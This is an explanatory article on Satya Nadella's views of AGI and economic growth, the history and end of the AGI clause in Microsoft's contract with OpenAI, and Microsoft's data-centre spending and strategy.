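# Satya Nadella on AGI, economic growth and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

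## Who is Satya Nadella, and why did Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depend on AGI?

Satya Nadella, an engineer who joined Microsoft in 1992, has been its chief executive since 2014 and is also its chairman. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, makes it a hyperscaler, a company that rents out computing from a worldwide network of very large data centres. In 2019 Microsoft began financing OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. OpenAI's models read and produce text as tokens, small units often no longer than a word, and developers who build on the models pay by the token.

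OpenAI's stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Until April 2026, some of Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of the money OpenAI owed it, depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft accepted those terms under Nadella, who later dismissed declarations of AGI as nonsense.

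### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's motives comes from a lawsuit. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued it along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of turning a charity into a business, and Microsoft of helping. Nadella testified in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. A week later an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported. The jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so the case is more useful for its documents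 than for any findings about Microsoft.

GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the exhibits, described them as a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support its case. Still, they were written at the time of the events, and the early ones show Microsoft's executives discussing whether OpenAI, a demanding customer, deserved a discount.

In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for enough Azure computing to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. He estimated that it would cost around $300 million at list prices, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

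Microsoft's executives still had doubts about OpenAI in January 2018. TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) quotes an email in which Nadella told them, "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing." He added that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory and seen no sign of this. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the processors used to train AI), but he also worried that OpenAI would go to Amazon and disparage Azure if Microsoft rejected it.

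Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Judging by the emails, it did so because it had become worried about Google's lead in AI. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. AGI hardly came up in these exchanges, though it featured prominently in the press release.

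The deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gave it a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure revenue, since OpenAI had capped what investors could earn on their stakes. She was unimpressed by the cap, noting that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in 2021, which it disclosed only in 2023, and another $10 billion in January 2023.

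Nadella had worried about this growing reliance before Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, which Musk's lawyer questioned him about at trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system licensed from Microsoft, which later outgrew IBM. Nadella called the OpenAI investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams had less computing power. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, so he wanted secure access to the intellectual property the partnership produced.

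A January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to the company's board projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. A footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, enough to roughly double the figure in four years. Nadella told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and said the return could just as easily have been zero. He also testified that the motive had been commercial from the beginning, Quartz reported. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the partnership, according to Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive.

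### What Microsoft stood to lose

Given that background, it seems odd that Microsoft accepted the AGI clause, but the clause makes more sense from OpenAI's side. In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and did not want to become a product company, so it proposed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman saw no conflict with the laboratory's founding ideals. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and that the licences existed to pay for the pursuit of AGI. Investors could profit from anything OpenAI built before AGI, but the nonprofit would keep control of AGI itself.

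OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had attained AGI. Once it did, that system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* both quote this wording from OpenAI's page on its structure. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the decision, so the clause favoured OpenAI.

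The software developer Simon Willison summarises the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void" (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), but OpenAI's language was narrower. The licences applied to pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft would presumably have kept the models it already had and lost access to the AGI system that made them obsolete. That would still have been a serious loss, because Microsoft had put OpenAI's models into its main products.

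The contract's test for AGI was vague. The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as a trial exhibit, and TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported the wording. It uses the Charter's definition, put into the singular: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This works well enough as a mission statement, but leaves a lot to dispute when used as a condition for ending commercial rights. For example, it is unclear whether "most" means most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill, and whether a system has to do the work in practice or only in tests. Under the original arrangement, the directors of a nonprofit, who owed Microsoft nothing, settled such questions.

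### The board crisis of November 2023

Microsoft had little say over OpenAI's directors, who fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman got the news. Nadella testified that he had known nothing beforehand and thought the board should have contacted its largest investor. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said he could not get clear answers when he asked the directors for their reasons.

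By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to house Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. In his deposition he called this "definitely not my preferred thing", but he feared that OpenAI's people would leave for competitors. He later confirmed an estimate that taking on the whole staff would have cost about $25 billion, including the equity they would have forfeited.

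In public, Nadella pressed for changes to OpenAI's governance. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that he said "Surprises are bad" on 20 November but left open whether Microsoft would seek a board seat. He was blunter on a podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher: "we're never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised" (Fortune, 2024). He also told Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer presented that line to the jury as a boast that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have held rights in what OpenAI had built if OpenAI had imploded.

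Altman returned on 21 November with a new board, and text messages show Nadella and his colleagues commenting on candidates Altman proposed. Nadella testified that he objected to two, Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined. Nadella stressed that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Redmond Magazine's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown* reports that he also testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to intellectual property but no control of OpenAI. He was right about the contract, but GeekWire fairly described the influence shown in that week's texts as "something closer to a shadow veto".

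OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive without warning Microsoft. The firing did not appear to be about AGI, but the same board could exclude OpenAI's best model from Microsoft's licence by declaring it AGI.

### A price on AGI

By then the test had a second part, set by a 2023 agreement that the companies had not disclosed and that the technology site The Information reported in December 2024. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. The total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was added to a definition much like the Charter's.

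The $100 billion was the cap on investors' profits, so the condition prevented OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off until it had a system capable of generating enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was due. Headlines shortened this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which made it sound sillier than it was. The $92 billion in Smith's memo is close enough to the reported total to suggest that both figures came from the same caps, though neither company has confirmed the link. The clause was originally meant to protect the nonprofit, but the condition gave investors considerable protection too. The companies could still dispute whether a system met the condition, because its ability to generate $100 billion would be a forecast. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029.

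On a podcast in February 2025, Nadella said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking," and proposed economic growth as a better measure. The remark stunned some OpenAI officials, partly because Altman had once described Nadella as an "AGI believer", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarised. The Journal also reported that some Microsoft executives said they had never wanted the clause.

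Nadella's opinion also suited Microsoft, which had a contractual reason to want nobody at OpenAI to claim AGI and was about to renegotiate those terms. That doesn't show he was insincere. Microsoft's leaders had heard in 2018 that AGI breakthroughs were imminent, when no such clause existed, and had not invested. But a listener in 2025 could not tell whether he was giving his own judgment or protecting Microsoft's interest, and OpenAI's officials had good reason not to try.

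### How the clause ended

Microsoft had bargaining power because its 2019 investment came with approval rights over major changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

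The two companies announced their settlement on 28 October 2025 in a joint text (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received roughly 27% of the new corporation, then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's share at 26%. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

On AGI the text changed both the procedure and the stakes. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. And a verified declaration would no longer cost Microsoft the models. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered post-AGI systems, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Four things would still end with AGI:

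- the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence;
- Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models;
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue;
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would lapse in 2030 in any case.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply, but the companies set those limits well above the scale of the leading systems at the time.

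The October text did not define AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Nadella and Altman discussed the deal on the BG2 podcast soon afterwards but offered no shared definition or timeline. The companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. Nadella could tolerate this vagueness because a panel that would be slow to convene and hard to convince suited Microsoft, which kept its exclusivity and its revenue until AGI was verified.

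The arrangement lasted six months and ran into trouble over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and its cloud arm would become the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. In a joint statement the same day, published by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft insisted that nothing between them had changed, including the contractual definition of AGI, the process for determining it, and Microsoft's exclusive licence. Azure remained the only host for "stateless" APIs, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests, but the October text had not limited Azure's exclusivity to stateless APIs.

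Microsoft nonetheless worried that selling OpenAI's products through Amazon could breach the Azure contract. Nadella and Altman personally negotiated a solution over several weeks, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft published the resulting terms on 27 April 2026. The table compares them with the October terms and the position Microsoft (2025) described in January 2025.

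| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030, for pre-AGI technology | Through 2032, post-AGI models included; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud; OpenAI products normally launch first on Azure |
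| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Contract runs through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, under a total cap |
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | No longer affects these terms |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took as the end of the clause. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way. The announcement also does not mention the confidential research methods, which leaves open whether Microsoft's access to them could still lapse early.

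Each company gave up something it had fought for. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence and can no longer keep OpenAI's models off rival clouds, though it also no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft by reaching AGI. Those payments stay at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, a source told CNBC, according to Quartz (2026), and The Information put the cap on the total at $38 billion. If earlier payments don't count towards the cap, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue, compared with the little over $20 billion it took in during 2025.

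## What does Nadella mean by judging AI by economic growth?

Nadella made his remark about benchmark hacking while answering a question about revenue. In *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, Dwarkesh Patel noted that Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, which would grow tenfold in about four years if the trend held, and asked what Microsoft would do with that much machine intelligence. Nadella said he would first check growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). People kept comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, so he wanted to see "that Industrial Revolution type of growth". He then dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and said that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%".

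Patel's summary of the interview says that Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth", but Nadella said neither. He objected to how people define AGI and offered 10% growth as a standard, without giving a date. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he was politely saying AGI would not come soon. That is a reasonable inference, but he did not say it directly.

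His spending also suggests that 10% was not a forecast, since someone who expected that growth within a few years would probably have built faster. Patel pointed out that imminent growth at that rate would justify spending $800 billion on computing instead of $80 billion. Nadella accepted the logic but said that supply and demand have to match at some point, so he watched the revenue from customers' use of the models.

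### How high is the bar?

Nadella gave three figures for the growth he had in mind: "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". The 5% applies to rich countries, after inflation. He did not explain the 7% or say whether the 10% was before or after inflation. The two may be the same target before and after inflation, since 10% growth with 3% inflation is about 7% after inflation, but this is a guess.

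Nadella also understated current growth. He said the developed world has "2% growth and if you adjust for inflation it's zero". Statistical agencies normally remove inflation before they report growth, so 2% already means 2% more goods and services, and Nadella was subtracting inflation twice. The mistake has little effect on his proposal, since going from 2% to 5% would still be an enormous change.

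The table starts from a world economy of $100 trillion, the round figure Patel used, and holds prices constant.

| Annual growth | Added in the first year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 trillion | 35 | $122 trillion |
| 5% | $5 trillion | 14 | $163 trillion |
| 7% | $7 trillion | 10 | $197 trillion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 7 | $259 trillion |

"Industrial Revolution type of growth" is an odd name for the bottom row. Economic historians usually put British growth in that period at between 1% and 3% a year, which was remarkable mainly because it lasted. China grew about 10% a year for three decades, but largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do. China's record also shows that fast growth in one country would be weak evidence about AI unless somebody could trace the cause.

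### New work for old

Nadella objected to defining AGI as a machine that can do everything people do at a computer, which is roughly the definition Patel put to him, because "cognitive labor is not a static thing". For example, an AI agent can sort his inbox, a job he would gladly give up, but he then has the new job of reviewing the three drafts the agent picks out for him. When Patel asked whether AI would ever do that second task, Nadella said it might, but then "there will be a third thing".

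He made the same argument from history at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). Nadella said that if somebody in the early 1980s had predicted that 4 billion people would wake up every morning and start typing, everyone would have asked why, since offices already had a pool of typists. Then computers created a whole class of knowledge work.

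Nadella is right about the history, but word processors could not do the new work they made possible. A system that met the definition in OpenAI's Charter could do most of that new work. His argument therefore holds only if new tasks appear faster than AI learns them, or if people remain cheaper than machines at enough of them. Patel gave the example of horses, which are still useful on some terrain although nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and can do many other things. This is a different argument and a partial concession, because he accepts that office work might mostly disappear and relies on society to value something else.

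The argument is stronger against claims to have achieved AGI than against the possibility of AGI. If the list of valuable work keeps changing, passing a test built from today's tasks does not show that a laboratory's system can do most of the work in a future economy. But the argument does not rule out building a system that can.

### Why growth would come late

Nadella expects growth only after firms reorganise their work, which he thinks will happen slowly. He told Patel that before the personal computer, a multinational produced a forecast by sending faxes around, which somebody turned into a memo. People then wrote in numbers, and the forecast arrived perhaps in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email helped because companies changed the whole procedure. He compared what AI requires to Lean, the manufacturing method of continually removing waste from a process. He had held a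 version of this view since at least April 2024, when Jones (2024), in *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's AI payoff hinges on other companies*, reported him saying that customers had to do "the hard work" of changing their cultures.

In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Nadella gave a rough timeline for this growth. He said that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after 70 years of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and countries until it changes how work is done. This time, he said, it might take 20 or 25 years. But he cited 70, 150 and 200 years within a few sentences and added "if we're lucky", so the comparison gives an order of magnitude at most.

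Diffusion became his main theme. In "Looking Ahead to 2026", a blog post from the end of December 2025, he argued that AI was leaving its discovery phase and that people could start to separate "spectacle" from "substance". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explains that he described a "model overhang", in which models can already do more than people have learned to use them for. Closing the gap would take systems that coordinate several models and agents and manage their memory and access rights. Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* (2025) reports that he wanted to measure progress by outcomes for individuals and society. That standard is much easier to meet than a target for GDP growth.

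Three weeks later, at Davos, he told the BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink that "diffusion is everything". He offered a test that would not take decades. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reported him saying that it would be a "telltale sign" of a bubble if people were still talking only about technology firms, and that to avoid one the benefits had to be "much more evenly spread". He was confident that AI would pass, but the evidence at the time was poor. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge*, cited alongside his remarks a PwC survey of chief executives in which only 10% to 12% of companies reported benefits from AI in revenue or costs, and 56% reported no benefit.

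Nadella also said at Davos that the job of every economy is "to translate tokens into economic growth", according to Arab News' *Economies must turn AI tokens into growth, says Microsoft CEO* (2026). Technology Record's *AI diffusion and infrastructure high on the agenda at Davos* quotes him as saying that GDP growth anywhere would be "directly correlated" with tokens per dollar per watt, his measure of how much AI output a data centre yields for the money and power it uses. This fits badly with his other claims, because if growth depends on firms changing how they work, cheap tokens are only part of what an economy needs. A country could have the cheapest tokens in the world while its civil service still relied on outdated technology. Microsoft also sells tokens, so Nadella has a commercial interest in linking them to growth.

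In September 2026, Nadella said of his own industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed." Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, took the remarks as a rebuke to AI enthusiasts, including some of Microsoft's own executives. On 6 December he published an essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", arguing that models are already capable enough for much everyday office work. He argued that companies should therefore ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", according to Constantin (2026) in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. He borrowed the reasoning from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each extra search for information brings a smaller return.

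### The growth figures so far

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026). That is close to the 5% Nadella wants from rich countries, but it projects one quarter's growth of about 1.1% over a full year, and the country had faster quarters before ChatGPT existed.

The composition of growth also matters, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. Axios attributed the government's upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Nadella ruled out such investment as proof in February 2025, when he said that the growth "can't just be supply-side".

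Productivity is a better guide to whether firms are getting more done. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output has lately grown by a little over 3% a year, about a third of Nadella's headline figure.

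AI has not passed the growth test, but on Nadella's timetable it would not be expected to have passed yet. The result is therefore hard to use, because growth in 2026 would be ordinary whether AI is overrated or will transform the economy by the 2040s.

### What the test would miss

Patel doubted that the growth test was an alternative to AGI. Wages account for around $60 trillion of the world economy, he said, so adding tens of trillions of dollars means automating labour or supplementing it on a huge scale. After six years, a world growing at 10% would produce about $64 trillion a year more than one growing at 2%, which is more than the world's total wages today. That supports Patel's view, because so much extra output would be hard to produce without machines that can do most of what people do.

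Nadella did not dispute this and turned to what would happen to workers. If Patel is right, 10% growth would be a late effect of AGI, and anyone who expects that growth must also expect something like AGI. The 5% target for rich countries is easier to reconcile with Nadella's picture of AI as a "cognitive amplifier" for people who are still working.

The delay in GDP figures matters more for some decisions than for others. An investor deciding whether the industry has overbuilt can learn something from them even when they come late. But someone who must decide this year whether a new model may run a company's accounts, or whether it meets a definition in a contract, can't wait for two decades of national statistics. People test individual systems, including with the benchmarks Nadella mocked, because they need those answers early.

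Growth figures are also nearly useless for detecting danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might add almost nothing to GDP, and spending on cleanup after a cyberattack counts as output. Nadella hasn't proposed growth as the only thing to watch, so this is not a serious objection to his view. He told Patel that legal liability would limit deployment whatever the technology could do, and his December essay treats the debate about the pace of AI development as separate from AI's economic use.

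Nadella's motives are also open to suspicion. Windows Central set his February 2025 remark beside reports of the profit-based definition of AGI. But the AGI clause gave Microsoft an interest in playing down AGI from 2019 until April 2026, so the timing of a sceptical remark in that period is weak evidence of his motive. A change in his view when that interest changed would be better evidence, but he continued to emphasise diffusion after the clause ended. Microsoft also still had a broader commercial interest in diffusion, because if every firm adopts AI, many will rent computing from Microsoft.

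### Who gets the growth?

GDP counts income without regard to who receives it, a problem Nadella acknowledged. He told Patel that a stable democracy "can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor", and said that the roughly 60% of income that goes to labour "has to be revalued". He suggested that some work that now pays well might become a commodity, while other work, such as helping a patient with physical therapy, might come to pay better. He admitted that this might be naive. He did not say what would cause the revaluation, and it is not obvious that physical therapists would earn more in a market where machines do the expensive work.

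Labour's share of income in the United States is moving the wrong way. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The measure leaves out what the self-employed earn, so it isn't directly comparable with Nadella's 60%, and the share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots could have affected it. Still, the economy grew quickly in that quarter while labour's share was at a historic low, and a test based only on growth would count that as a good result.

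Microsoft cut roughly 15,000 jobs in 2025. In a July memo to employees, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) acknowledged the "seeming incongruence" of laying people off while the company was thriving "by every objective measure" and investing more than ever. He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value", meaning that a technology company's past success does not guarantee its future success.

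In the memo, Nadella does not blame AI for the cuts, and he writes that total headcount was "relatively unchanged", so Microsoft was hiring as well as laying people off. The layoffs therefore don't prove that software had replaced 15,000 people. But Nadella also wrote that the industry was rewarding some talent "at levels never seen before". In that situation, labour as a whole can keep its return while many individual workers lose theirs, and his remarks to Patel don't address this possibility.

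When Nadella said at Davos that AI would create "surplus everywhere", Fink replied that surplus could be scary and asked, "Does surplus mean fewer workers?" Fink then added a question about how AI would spread across economies, and Nadella answered that one instead.

### "AGI-pilled"

In November 2026 Nadella told reporters at Microsoft's Ignite conference that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. The Verge first reported the remark, and Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes its report at length. The headline omits his qualification that he was speaking only about the economy and how politics might organise it around AGI. He did not say that AGI had arrived or when it would.

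He had come to take the loss of human work more seriously. In February 2025 he had asked Patel, "why are we worried that all cognitive labor will go away?" Now he asked what a firm would be for if "all of human capital collapses into token capital", his term for the AI capability that a firm owns. He still posed this as a hypothetical, but he called it "the debate", whereas earlier he had treated the worry as a misunderstanding of how tools work. His view had been shifting since at least June, when he wrote in an essay that there was "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries" (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*).

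The timing is somewhat suspicious. He embraced the word seven months after AGI had stopped affecting Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. At the same roundtable he warned of a single AI model becoming a monopoly and of everyone ending up as "some affiliate of Anthropic", a competitor that had just released new office products. In 2025 talk of AGI could cost Microsoft money, and by late 2026 it helped him argue against a rival. This change is better evidence of a commercial motive than the 2025 remark alone, but models had also improved a great deal in the meantime, which is a good reason to take the prospect more seriously.

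His concern about labour changed little. He told the reporters that no one could win a democratic election "if there's only capital and there's no labor", and he doubted that such a system would count as an economy. It could still grow at 10% a year, so the benchmark he proposed in February 2025 should also require, at a minimum, that people continue to earn a living from their work.

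## How do his views shape what Microsoft builds and whom it works with?

If AI takes 20 years to show up in growth figures, a company that builds data centres has to decide how much to build in the meantime. AI chips lose most of their value in about five years, so a company that prepared for AGI to arrive in 2028 would have to replace its chips twice if it arrived in 2040.

In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), Patel asked Nadella what a hyperscaler should do if it expected the advances Altman predicted within three years to arrive in 2040 instead. Nadella divided the spending on computing into two parts. Computing for research should grow on a schedule, perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years, and the company should treat it as a research expense that needs no customers. "The rest is all demand driven," he said. Microsoft can build that part ahead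 of demand, as long as its demand plan "doesn't go completely off kilter".

This approach means Microsoft doesn't have to bet on when AGI will arrive. The research budget lets it compete if AGI comes early, and the demand plan limits its losses if AGI comes late. The demand plan is the weak part, because some of the largest orders come from AI laboratories, and Nadella said in the same interview that a laboratory trying to raise money has to "put some numbers out there". Microsoft also doesn't report research computing separately, so outsiders can't check how closely it follows the rule.

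### The sites Microsoft gave up

In February 2025 Nadella told Patel that "there will be overbuild", as in the dotcom era. He expected companies and countries to race to add computing capacity and prices to fall, and said he was "thrilled" that he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Microsoft had already slowed its data-centre expansion. In the second half of 2024 it gave up sites it had planned to lease, and competitors including Google, Meta and Oracle took them. That account comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who joined Dwarkesh Patel for the November interview. Before the pause, Dylan Patel had forecast that Microsoft would have data centres able to draw 12 to 13 gigawatts of power by 2028. His new estimate was about 9.5. He expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to overtake it by the end of 2027 while earning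 gross margins of 35%. He thought Microsoft had created a new competitor by refusing the work.

Nadella replied that much of that work was renting bare machines to one AI laboratory for a limited time, and he did not want to be "a hoster for one company". A customer that large would eventually build its own data centres. He preferred a fleet that could train and run many companies' models, because those customers also buy storage, databases and ordinary computing, which he expected to bring in much of the profit. He also did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of Nvidia chips when the next would need different power and cooling. Some capacity also had to be outside the United States, because European rules prevent Microsoft from sending every request to data centres in Texas.

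These are good reasons to turn down a contract with OpenAI, but Dylan Patel pointed out that Microsoft could have built the extra 3.5 gigawatts and used them for its own products. Nadella answered that he might want the capacity in other countries, or spread over 2027 and 2028. This answer was less convincing, because Microsoft was already short of capacity. Hood, the finance chief, had expected the shortage to ease in the financial year that began in July 2025. By October she was telling investors, "We know we're behind", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft was also renting capacity from smaller specialist firms such as Nebius and Lambda. In July 2026 it was giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, ahead of Azure's customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

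The glut that Nadella predicted had not arrived by the end of 2026. It still could, since his prediction was for 2027 and 2028 and shortages often lead to overbuilding. But Microsoft probably underestimated demand in 2024, and it lost sales by being cautious.

He has also only partly avoided dependence on one customer. On the July 2026 earnings call, Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from outside the companies that develop leading models (Microsoft, 2026). But contracts for future work had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, and only 25% without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion of the total, or about a third.

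### Power, chips or demand?

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier. The company expected to spend about $170 billion in the calendar year, including more than $50 billion in the final quarter, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). The annual figure is roughly twice the $80 billion that Dwarkesh Patel asked about in February 2025.

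Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that the quarter's spending was below Microsoft's own forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood blamed the shortfall on late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Azure's revenue still rose 48%.

Supply is therefore the limit, but it is less clear which part. In autumn 2025, Nadella said on the BG2 podcast that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. A year later, Microsoft did not say whether the late capacity was waiting for power, chips or construction. Parts, especially memory, had also become more expensive.

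Hood has responded to fears of overbuilding by saying that Microsoft can stop quickly. According to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, about three quarters of the spending now goes on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, up from roughly half the year before. If demand fell, Microsoft would buy fewer chips and delay some buildings. That would limit future losses, but the chips it already owned would keep losing value whether or not anyone rented them. Nadella seems aware of the risk. He told investors in July that everyone was reading about 1873, the year of a financial panic that followed reckless railway building in the United States.

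### Tokens per dollar per watt

When capacity is short, getting more from existing machines is the quickest way to grow. In October 2025 Nadella described Microsoft's aim as "maximizing tokens per dollar per watt", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion a year to own and run, draws 100 megawatts and produces 500 trillion tokens a year. Each million tokens then costs $2. If engineers improve the software so that the same chips produce 1,000 trillion tokens with the same power, the cost falls to $1 per million and the score doubles. Nadella told the two Patels that software had raised the output of a given family of GPT models by five or ten times, and perhaps 40 times in some cases.

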